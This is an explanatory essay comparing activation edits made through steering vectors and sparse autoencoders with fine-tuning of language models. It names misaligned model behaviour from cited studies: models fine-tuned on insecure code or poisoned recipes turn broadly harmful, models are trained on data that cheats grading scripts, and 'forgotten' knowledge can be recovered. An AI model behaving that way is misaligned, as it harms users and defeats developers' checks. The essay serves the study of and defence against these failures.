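# Editing a language model's internal representations versus fine-tuning it, and the limits of edits made through sparse autoencoders

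## Two ways to change what a language model says

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers often want to change what a model says, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests, admit when it does not know something, or keep to one language. The easiest method is to write a better prompt, since that leaves the model itself unchanged. If prompting falls short, developers usually turn to fine-tuning, which changes the model's stored numbers by training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. A less common approach leaves those numbers unchanged and edits the intermediate results that the model uses to compute each answer. Much of the recent work on such edits uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break the intermediate results into parts that people can try to name.

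### One prompt, from tokens to an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers in each vector (Kazei, 2026, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*).

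The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-1.7B. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it reads. It computes an update and adds it on, so each token carries a running total through the model. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write one layer's work as

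$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has added its share. (They leave out some rescaling steps.) Follow the equation back to the first layer and $h_\ell$ turns out to be the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation.

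Information flows only forwards along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example "The bar closes at 4", in which the vector for "bar" cannot use "closes" to determine which kind of bar is meant. So in the Dallas prompt, the vector at the last word, "is", has to gather whatever information the answer needs. After the final layer, the model turns that vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Austin" has the highest probability, and the model appends it to the text and runs again to get the next token.

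### Where fine-tuning acts and where an edit acts

The weights are the stored numbers that determine what each attention block and MLP adds to the residual stream. They stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning changes them once, beforehand, and the model processes every later prompt with the changed weights.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and the answers they want, then adjust the weights in many small steps that each make the next token of a wanted answer a little more probable. Training from human preferences uses comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will favour, then tune the language model to score well on those predictions. Direct preference optimisation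 skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, can do either while training far fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only an addition to it, the product $BA$ of two narrow matrices. If $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048, it has about 4.2 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ is 2,048 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 2,048, so together they have 32,768.

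All of this is behavioural fine-tuning. The examples and ratings concern the model's outputs and don't constrain how it produces them internally.

An activation edit happens later, while the model is processing a prompt. Extra code pauses the computation at a chosen layer and changes the vector there, and the remaining layers compute from the altered version. The weights don't change, so removing the extra code restores the original model on the next run.

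Lindsey and colleagues made edits of this kind on the Dallas prompt. They had found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas representation and switched on one for California, which they had located with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the representation of "capital" instead, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital city. A developer could also get "Sacramento" by fine-tuning on that answer, but the example would not determine whether the model learns a new location for Dallas or a new capital for Texas.

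Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because it is tidy, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute.

### Steering vectors

The simplest activation edit adds the same vector on every run. A vector that serves this purpose, by pushing outputs towards some chosen property, is a steering vector, and one cheap way to get one is to subtract two averages. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares methods of controlling models, define this difference in means as

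$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ is the set of activations from texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and $H^-$ is the set from texts that do not. Their benchmark needs only 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. They scale $w$ to length one and steer by replacing each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$. They choose $\alpha$, which sets the steering strength, by trying several values on one set of instructions and testing the best one on another.

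The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as ordinary grammar, and leaves everything that differs, including differences unrelated to the concept. When Kazei subtracted the average activation on wrong answers from the average on refusals, the result also picked up the topics of the questions and how recent their subject matter was. Matching the texts carefully reduces this problem, but somebody still has to think of the concept first and then find texts for it.

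### Why researchers wanted sparse autoencoders

Researchers have looked for neurons that each represent a single concept and mostly have not found them. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, bits of programming code and proper names. Turning such a neuron up or down would affect how the model handles all of them.

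*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered an explanation. A model may have use for far more concepts than it has dimensions, and it can fit them in through superposition, which gives each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. For example, only two directions on a flat sheet of paper can be perpendicular, but three arrows, each standing for a concept, fit at 120 degrees to one another. If one concept is present at strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a unit that ignores negative readings recovers the right answer exactly. If two concepts are present at that strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the unit picks out the right two but at half their strength. Superposition therefore works well as long as few concepts occur at the same time, and in language any one passage involves only a few of the things a model knows about.

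A space with more dimensions has room for more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two directions chosen at random among 2,048 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, so a very large number of directions can coexist with little interference. A neuron corresponds to one axis of this space, and many concepts' directions will have some component along that axis, which would make the neuron polysemantic.

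Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding them does not prove superposition.

The idea that a model represents a concept as a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has a precedent in word vectors, where "men" minus "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, adding its direction to an activation should bring more of the concept into the output, and measuring how far an activation extends along the direction should show how much of the concept is already there. The strong version holds that every concept works like this and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. The weak version holds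 only that some concepts do, which is enough for steering with a single vector if the concept being steered is one of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a whole family of hypotheses under this name. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as an approximation that is useful in some settings, and there are known exceptions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds on both ideas. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and is trained to reconstruct each activation as closely as possible by adding up a few of them. The training doesn't specify which concepts to find. Researchers hope that allowing so few directions per activation will lead the SAE to learn the ones the model itself uses. Each unit of the SAE, together with its direction, is called a feature. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into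 more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The SAE that Kazei used on Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 features and reconstructs each activation from 50 of them.

Features are named after training, typically by another language model that reads passages on which a feature is active and proposes a label. If the label is right, the feature's direction can be used as a steering vector for that concept. One round of training supplies tens of thousands of candidate steering vectors, and nobody has to collect pairs of contrasting texts.

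### What it takes to show a cause

A label that fits the texts on which a feature is active is evidence of correlation, which is not enough for steering. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model refused 147 of them, usually with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and got 402 wrong. One SAE feature was active on every refusal, but it was also active on 49% of the wrong answers, so its activity alone did not show whether the model would refuse. Another feature, associated with apologies, was active on 97% of refusals.

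Both features looked like good candidates based on the correlations, but testing whether either one causes refusals requires changing the internal quantity directly and observing the effect. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the first feature's direction to the activation at the end of the prompt. When the addition was large enough, the most probable first word became the opening of a refusal in all 30 cases. Adding the apology feature's direction in the same way never produced an apology.

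The successful push made answers open like refusals, but only about a third of those answers went on to refuse. The rest answered the question. Kazei got the same share by forcing the opening words without changing the activations. In this model, the feature seems to control little beyond how the answer starts. These results come from thirty questions and one small model, so they are weak evidence for any more general claim.

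Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also use refusal as an example to distinguish kinds of claim. If an activation at some layer predicts refusal, one can read refusal off that layer. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect under the conditions of the test. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on unfamiliar prompts.

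Interventions can test whether a feature is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that forcing it on produces the behaviour, or necessary, meaning that removing it stops the behaviour. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested one feature both ways. They found an SAE feature in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model that is active on names the model does not recognise, whether of basketball players, films, songs or cities. On questions about unfamiliar names, the chat version of the model sometimes declined to answer and sometimes made something up. To test sufficiency, they added the feature's direction. The model then declined almost every time, and it even declined to answer a question about a famous player. To test necessity, they altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the feature's direction. This changes weights,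 but by a formula and without any training. Refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Passing the test for necessity does not imply passing the test for sufficiency, or the reverse, and both tests can mislead. Removing a feature that the model uses may change nothing visible, because the model may have a backup route to the same behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, from work by Makelov and colleagues, in which the sufficiency test misleads. The edit changed the model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, so it revealed nothing about how the model ordinarily reaches its answer. The paper concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

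That may not matter to someone who only wants the answer changed, but it matters a good deal to someone who chose to edit activations in order to know what they were changing. SAEs also have a mixed record as a tool for control. Wu and colleagues found that SAE steering performed much worse than fine-tuning, while Jørgensen and Hansen came close to LoRA's results on the same benchmark by choosing and labelling features differently. When is editing a model's activations preferable to fine-tuning it, and what limits the edits made through SAEs?

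## How a change to weights compares with a change to activations

Adding the same vector to an activation on every run has exactly the same effect as a particular change to the weights. Other activation edits match a weight change only approximately, or only on some inputs.

### A fixed steering vector is a bias

Much of the work inside a transformer layer consists of multiplying a vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adding a constant vector $b$, called the bias. The bias counts among the model's weights, and training can adjust it. Suppose somebody adds a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ to the output:

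$$Wh + b + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v)$$

Adding a steering vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to a layer's output is equivalent to adding $\alpha v$ to the layer's bias. A developer who has found a useful steering vector can therefore store it in the model's weights and run the model without extra code. The output of each MLP's last matrix is added directly to the residual stream, so raising its bias by $\alpha v$ shifts the residual stream by $\alpha v$ after that layer. Many current models have no bias there, but a developer can add one.

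This works only if the shift is the same at every token of every prompt. A bias can't act only on the model's answer, or only when a separate classifier flags a request.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put three methods into one formula:

$$h_{\text{next}} = (W + \alpha_1 \Delta W)\,h + (b + \alpha_2 \Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning a layer changes its weight matrix and bias, LoRA adds the low-rank product $BA$ to the matrix, and a steering vector changes only the bias.

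| Method | Change to the layer's output | Numbers to set if $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the layer | $\Delta W h + \Delta b$ | 4,196,352 |
| LoRA at rank 8 | $BAh$ | 32,768 |
| Fixed steering vector | $\Delta b$ | 2,048 |

Changing a weight matrix shifts its output by an amount that depends on the incoming activation $h$, while adding a fixed steering vector always shifts the output by the same amount.

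Some steering edits depend on the activation they change. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025), a post from a research group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, describes a range of edits, from a fixed vector, to a linear function of the activation, to a small neural network that takes the activation as input. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), in which researchers train a small edit to activations by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed, uses a linear function of the activation.

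Xu and colleagues also compared how models respond as each kind of change gets stronger. They changed one layer in Gemma 2 9B and one in Qwen 2.5 7B, multiplying the change by a range of strengths. For each prompt they had two matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They measured preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They based their measure of utility on the sum of the two probabilities, as a proxy for whether the model is still likely to write a sensible reply of either kind.

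As the strength of a change moves away from zero, preference changes almost linearly and then flattens out. Utility is highest near zero and falls in both directions. Xu and colleagues got curves of much the same shape from weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors, so the trade-off between expressing more of a concept and answering coherently is not specific to activation edits. They suggest that a large change of any kind pushes activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. Curves derived from that assumption fit their data well, but this supports the assumption only indirectly.

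The comparison also covers a narrower case than everyday fine-tuning, which usually changes many layers. Developers also use a fine-tuned model without scaling the learned change up or down. Even if the methods produce similar curves, one could work better than the other at the settings people would choose.

### What a small change does inside an MLP

It is harder to compare the two routes when the edit comes before an MLP, because the altered activation then has to pass through the MLP's nonlinear steps. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked this out for the gated MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

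$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\, z, \qquad z = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

The matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ each turn the activation into a longer vector. The nonlinear function $\phi$ moves most negative entries of the first vector towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies the result by the second vector entry by entry, so the first vector gates the second. The down-projection $W_d$ then turns the product $z$ into an update to the residual stream.

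Write $a_g$ for $W_g h$, $a_u$ for $W_u h$ and $\phi'$ for the slope of $\phi$. If the activation changes by a small $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

$$W_d\big[\,\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g \Delta h) \;+\; \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u \Delta h)\,\big]$$

If small changes to the three matrices are made instead, it changes by approximately

$$\Delta W_d\, z \;+\; W_d\big[\,\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g h) \;+\; \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u h)\,\big]$$

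The bracketed expressions have the same form, but in steering both parts come from a single $\Delta h$, while fine-tuning can change $W_g$ and $W_u$ independently. Fine-tuning also has an extra term, $\Delta W_d z$, from the down-projection.

The two changes can have the same effect on one input and different effects on another, as an example with single numbers shows. Let $W_g = 1$, $W_u = 2$ and $W_d = 3$, and let $\phi(x) = x$ for positive $x$, so that the output is $6h^2$. At $h = 1$ the output is 6. Adding 0.1 to the activation raises it to 7.26, and so does increasing $W_g$ and $W_u$ by 10% each. At $h = 2$ the original output is 24, but the same activation edit gives 26.46 and the same weight change gives 29.04. To match the weight change on every input, the edit would have to add $0.1h$, which varies with the activation, instead of a fixed amount.

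Both formulas are first-order approximations, so they leave out terms that grow with the square of the change. In the example, the formula for steering predicts 7.2 at $h = 1$, which is off by 0.06. If the shift is 1 instead of 0.1, the formula predicts 18 and the true output is 24, so the error is 6, a hundred times larger.

That matters because steering may need a large shift to have any visible effect, as Kazei's refusal edit did. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Under a first-order approximation, increasing the strength would only produce more of the same effect. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt trained his vectors to have these effects, so they don't show that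 ordinary steering vectors behave this way, but they do show that we can't rely on a vector's effect at one strength to predict its effect at another.

### The edit that would reproduce fine-tuning

An edit made after the MLP doesn't have to pass through the gates, and it can supply the missing $\Delta W_d z$ term directly. To study how much such an edit could do, Adila and colleagues define what they call the oracle:

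$$\delta h_{\text{oracle}} = h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

An activation edit that reproduces fine-tuning always exists. For any prompt, it is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's activation at the same layer. Adding this difference to the base model's activation gives the fine-tuned model's activation exactly. Computing the edit this way requires a finished fine-tuned model, so it can't serve as a shortcut. It remains an open question how complicated a function of the input the edit has to be.

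Where an edit is made also matters. In a Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% as large as the output of the whole layer. An edit based on the MLP's output alone would miss what attention contributed and what the residual stream already carried. They therefore edit the residual stream at the end of each layer, after attention and the MLP have both added their updates.

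Let $x$ be the MLP's input vector and $F(x)$ its hidden vector, so the layer outputs $x + W_2F(x)$. Adila and colleagues show that retraining $W_2$ leaves $x$ unchanged, while a linear edit after the layer changes $x$ and $W_2F(x)$ together. Neither method can change both terms independently.

Suppose $x$ and $W_2$ are single numbers and the layer outputs $x + W_2F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $W_2 = 1$, the layer turns −1 into −1, and 1 into 2. Suppose we want −2 and 3 instead. Retraining $W_2$ has no effect on the first case, because $F(-1) = 0$. Doubling the layer's output fixes the first case but turns the second into 4. Lowering $W_2$ to 0.5 and then doubling the output gives both desired values.

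In general, multiplying the layer's output by $A$ and replacing $W_2$ with $A^{-1}B$ gives $Ax + BF(x)$. The paper's proof mistakenly inverts $A - I$ instead of $A$, which in the example would leave $W_2$ at 1 and give 4 again. With this corrected, the proposition holds whenever $A$ has an inverse.

This result applies to restricted versions of both methods. It keeps $F$ fixed, whereas full fine-tuning also changes $W_g$, $W_u$ and the attention weights. It also covers only linear edits, although the oracle may be nonlinear.

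### How close trained activation edits come

Adila and colleagues tested edits of the form $h \to h + QPh$, where $P$ and $Q$ are narrow matrices like those in LoRA, but applied directly to the activation $h$. They placed a rank-8 edit at every layer, froze the model's weights and trained the edits by gradient descent on each task. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks covering reading comprehension, common sense, mathematics and long nested list operations.

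The activation edits came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning in average accuracy, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. They outperformed LoRA on average on the two 1-billion-parameter models. On Qwen 3 4B, however, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the activation edits 0.9 below it, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that the method consistently outperforms LoRA. With reinforcement learning, the edits raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10.2% to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

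These results do not apply to steering with an SAE feature. Adila and colleagues trained their edits on the task itself, at every layer, and let each edit vary with the activation. An SAE feature's direction comes from a dictionary learned without reference to the task, and researchers typically add it at a single layer.

The paper's closest test to SAE steering used one trained vector per layer, the same for every input. These vectors scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on average, and 11.8 points below it on the list operations with Qwen 3 4B. I expect an untrained direction at one layer to do worse, because these vectors were trained on the task, but the experiment didn't test that.

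Because weight changes and activation edits can express different things, Adila and colleagues also trained them jointly. This helped little at first because the same errors drive both updates early in training, so the two learned nearly the same change. They fixed this by forcing the edit to write only in directions perpendicular to those LoRA writes in. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning LoRA's output directions, this means replacing $Q$ with $(I - VV^\top)Q$.

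The paper reports gains of up to 3.8 points from joint training, but its scores support the method less strongly than the theory does. The 3.8-point figure matches the gap for Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more trained parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%, and full fine-tuning scored 88.2%. On Winogrande, a common-sense benchmark, rank-16 LoRA beat joint training on the same model by 64.3% to 59.3%. Joint training came out ahead on GSM8K with Gemma 3 1B, but only by 24.4% to 23.8%.

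### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A widely discussed weight edit from November 2026 turned out to be a form of steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without gradient training. The small model tends to repeat itself until it reaches its token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its attempts hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, that share fell to 33.1% and the model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

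*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then took the difference in means between the looping and the productive texts and rescaled it to length one to get a "loop direction", $u$.

Astra then turned to the down-projections in layers 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ of such a matrix is a vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to one entry of $z$. Some columns point partly along $u$ and so push the model towards looping. Astra altered them by the rule

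$$w_j \to w_j - k\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

With $k = 1$, the rule removes the part of a column that lies along $u$. Astra settled on $k = 6$, which reverses that part, so a column that contributed 0.2 along $u$ now contributes −1.0. Astra applied the rule only to the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along $u$ on looping text.

Every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector, so the change to the whole matrix has rank 1. Collect the multiples in a vector $s$, with zeros for the untouched columns, and

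$$\Delta W_d = u s^\top, \qquad \Delta W_d\, z = (s \cdot z)\,u$$

At each token, the edited layer adds $u$ to the residual stream, scaled by $s \cdot z$, which depends on how active the edited columns are. This is the $\Delta W_d z$ term from the fine-tuning formula, and it is exact here even for a large change because $W_d$ acts after the gates. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also concluded, in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, that Astra's edit is activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that varies linearly with the current activations.

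The choice of direction matters. On practice problems, removing the $u$ component from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction instead raised it only to 12.5%. With the final choice of columns and strength, accuracy reached 55%.

The strength can be set in other ways. Barry looked for an $s$ that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ by at least a set amount and barely moves productive ones. Both requirements are linear in $s$, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve for it. With Astra's $u$ and only 8 columns per layer, his version scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. Wang and colleagues kept $u$ fixed and trained $s$, which also improved on Astra's edit.

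They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own attempts at problems. Barry saw a smaller difference. A direction taken from Qwen's own attempts scored 3.9 points lower on MATH-500 and slightly higher on an instruction-following test.

Takehi and colleagues describe the result as "natively editing" weights. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects that Astra did not fix Qwen by reading its raw weights. Astra wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

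The Qwen edit seems to have raised the mathematics score by removing an obstacle to an ability the model already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

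### Where the change goes and how it is chosen

Astra's edit changes weights, but its direction comes from comparing activations on two kinds of text. Ferrando and colleagues similarly used a formula to alter weight matrices so that they no longer write along an SAE feature's direction. Adila and colleagues instead used gradient descent to train edits to activations, optimizing them for their effect on the model's answers without requiring them to correspond to any concept. A developer who uses such an edit has no more reason to know what it changed inside the model than after training with LoRA.

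So knowing what an edit changes depends on how its direction was chosen. A difference in means or an SAE feature provides a direction that someone can examine before making the edit, and the direction is the same whether it is applied through a bias, a weight matrix or extra code. The direction's label may still be wrong.

What an edit can do depends on whether it changes weights or activations. A fixed vector adds the same amount to the activations at every token, while a changed weight matrix can add more at some tokens than at others. Fine-tuning can also change the attention weights directly, and so change which earlier tokens a layer draws on. An edit to the residual stream can influence which tokens are used only through the activations it passes to later layers. However, the code that applies an activation edit can switch it on or off according to conditions outside the model.

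Experiments often change both where an edit is made and how it is chosen, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that runs two small fine-tunes of a model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gives a direction that a developer can add to the model's weights or subtract from them. In tests that included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than activation steering did before the model's general abilities suffered. But the method both edits the weights and uses training to choose the edit, and the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

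## Reasons to edit representations instead of fine-tuning, and their limits

Researchers give several reasons for editing activations instead of fine-tuning the model, most of which hold only in part. They argue that fine-tuning can teach a model more than the behaviour in the examples, and can fail to remove what it was meant to remove. They can also examine an edit before using it and undo it afterwards, and they may need less data.

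### What a model learns from examples

A set of training examples usually fits more than one rule. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant answered an ordinary request with code that contained a security hole, and gave no warning. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

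*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiment. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that a stated reason explains why an assistant would write insecure code without ill will. Without a stated reason, the examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "be an assistant that harms people".

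How often the trained model misbehaves depends on which questions it is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking each to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 finished that sentence with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun. Since any fine-tuning can make a model behave slightly worse, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as affected only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did. GPT-4o was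 affected, but among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected in both of two training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four of the large models it covers, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

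Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can mostly avoid the broader misbehaviour by stopping training earlier. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before the misbehaviour appeared. The average over seven affected runs was also 93%. This remedy takes little extra work, but finding the stopping point requires a behavioural test that detects the misbehaviour. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

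Dubiński and colleagues found larger gaps in such tests. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. They also tried adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look a little like the training data. With that instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

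Further training on good examples reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the Python instruction, but this was about ten times the rate without it.

*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives an especially clear case in which the training examples don't determine what a model learns. The bad examples were programming solutions that cheated the grading script, each with a prompt saying that passing the script was the only goal. A small model trained on these alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the model before this fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues then added clean examples with an ordinary prompt until only a fifth of the data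 was bad, and the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 16%.

They explain this with a regression model, which two variables are enough to illustrate. Let $x_1 = 1$ when the prompt contains a programming task and $x_2 = 1$ when it contains the cheating instruction, and suppose the model learns to misbehave to the degree

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Every bad example has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $y = 1$, so any weights that add up to 1 fit. Among these, training inherently favours simple solutions, which in their account link the bad behaviour to the task. Adding a clean example with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $y = 0$, while keeping the bad examples the same, forces $w_1$ to 0 and $w_2$ to 1, so the model links the bad behaviour entirely to the instruction.

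The effects of narrow fine-tuning also depend partly on the model's state before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the model's activations on the test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward.

An activation edit avoids some of this uncertainty, because the developer specifies exactly what changes at the chosen layer. But the later layers still determine what the change does, and its effects can spread as widely as those of fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Dunefsky and Cohan in which a single steering vector caused broad misalignment. Dunefsky and Cohan had trained the vector by gradient descent to make a model write vulnerable code, so, as with fine-tuning, they selected for one behaviour and got others as well. Emergent misalignment is therefore a reason to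 prefer editing only when the developer has some basis for choosing a direction besides its effect on the outputs.

### Abilities that remain after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can stop a model from showing an ability without removing it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models that they had trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning mostly added what they called a wrapper on top of the existing abilities, and a little more training could restore an ability that seemed lost.

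In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. The training barely changed the MLP vectors that promote toxic words. Instead, the model learned a small shift in its activations that kept those vectors from becoming active, and Lee and colleagues could reverse the effect.

Both studies used small models, but the same question arises with unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget something, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. A low score on questions about the topic could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer expresses it. Deeb and Roger proposed a test to tell these apart, which Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). The model is retrained on some of a set of unrelated facts it should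 have forgotten, then tested on the rest. The facts used for retraining give no clue to the others, so if accuracy on the others rises, the information was still in the weights.

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes models that passed standard forgetting tests but revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten when researchers reworded the questions or used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests.

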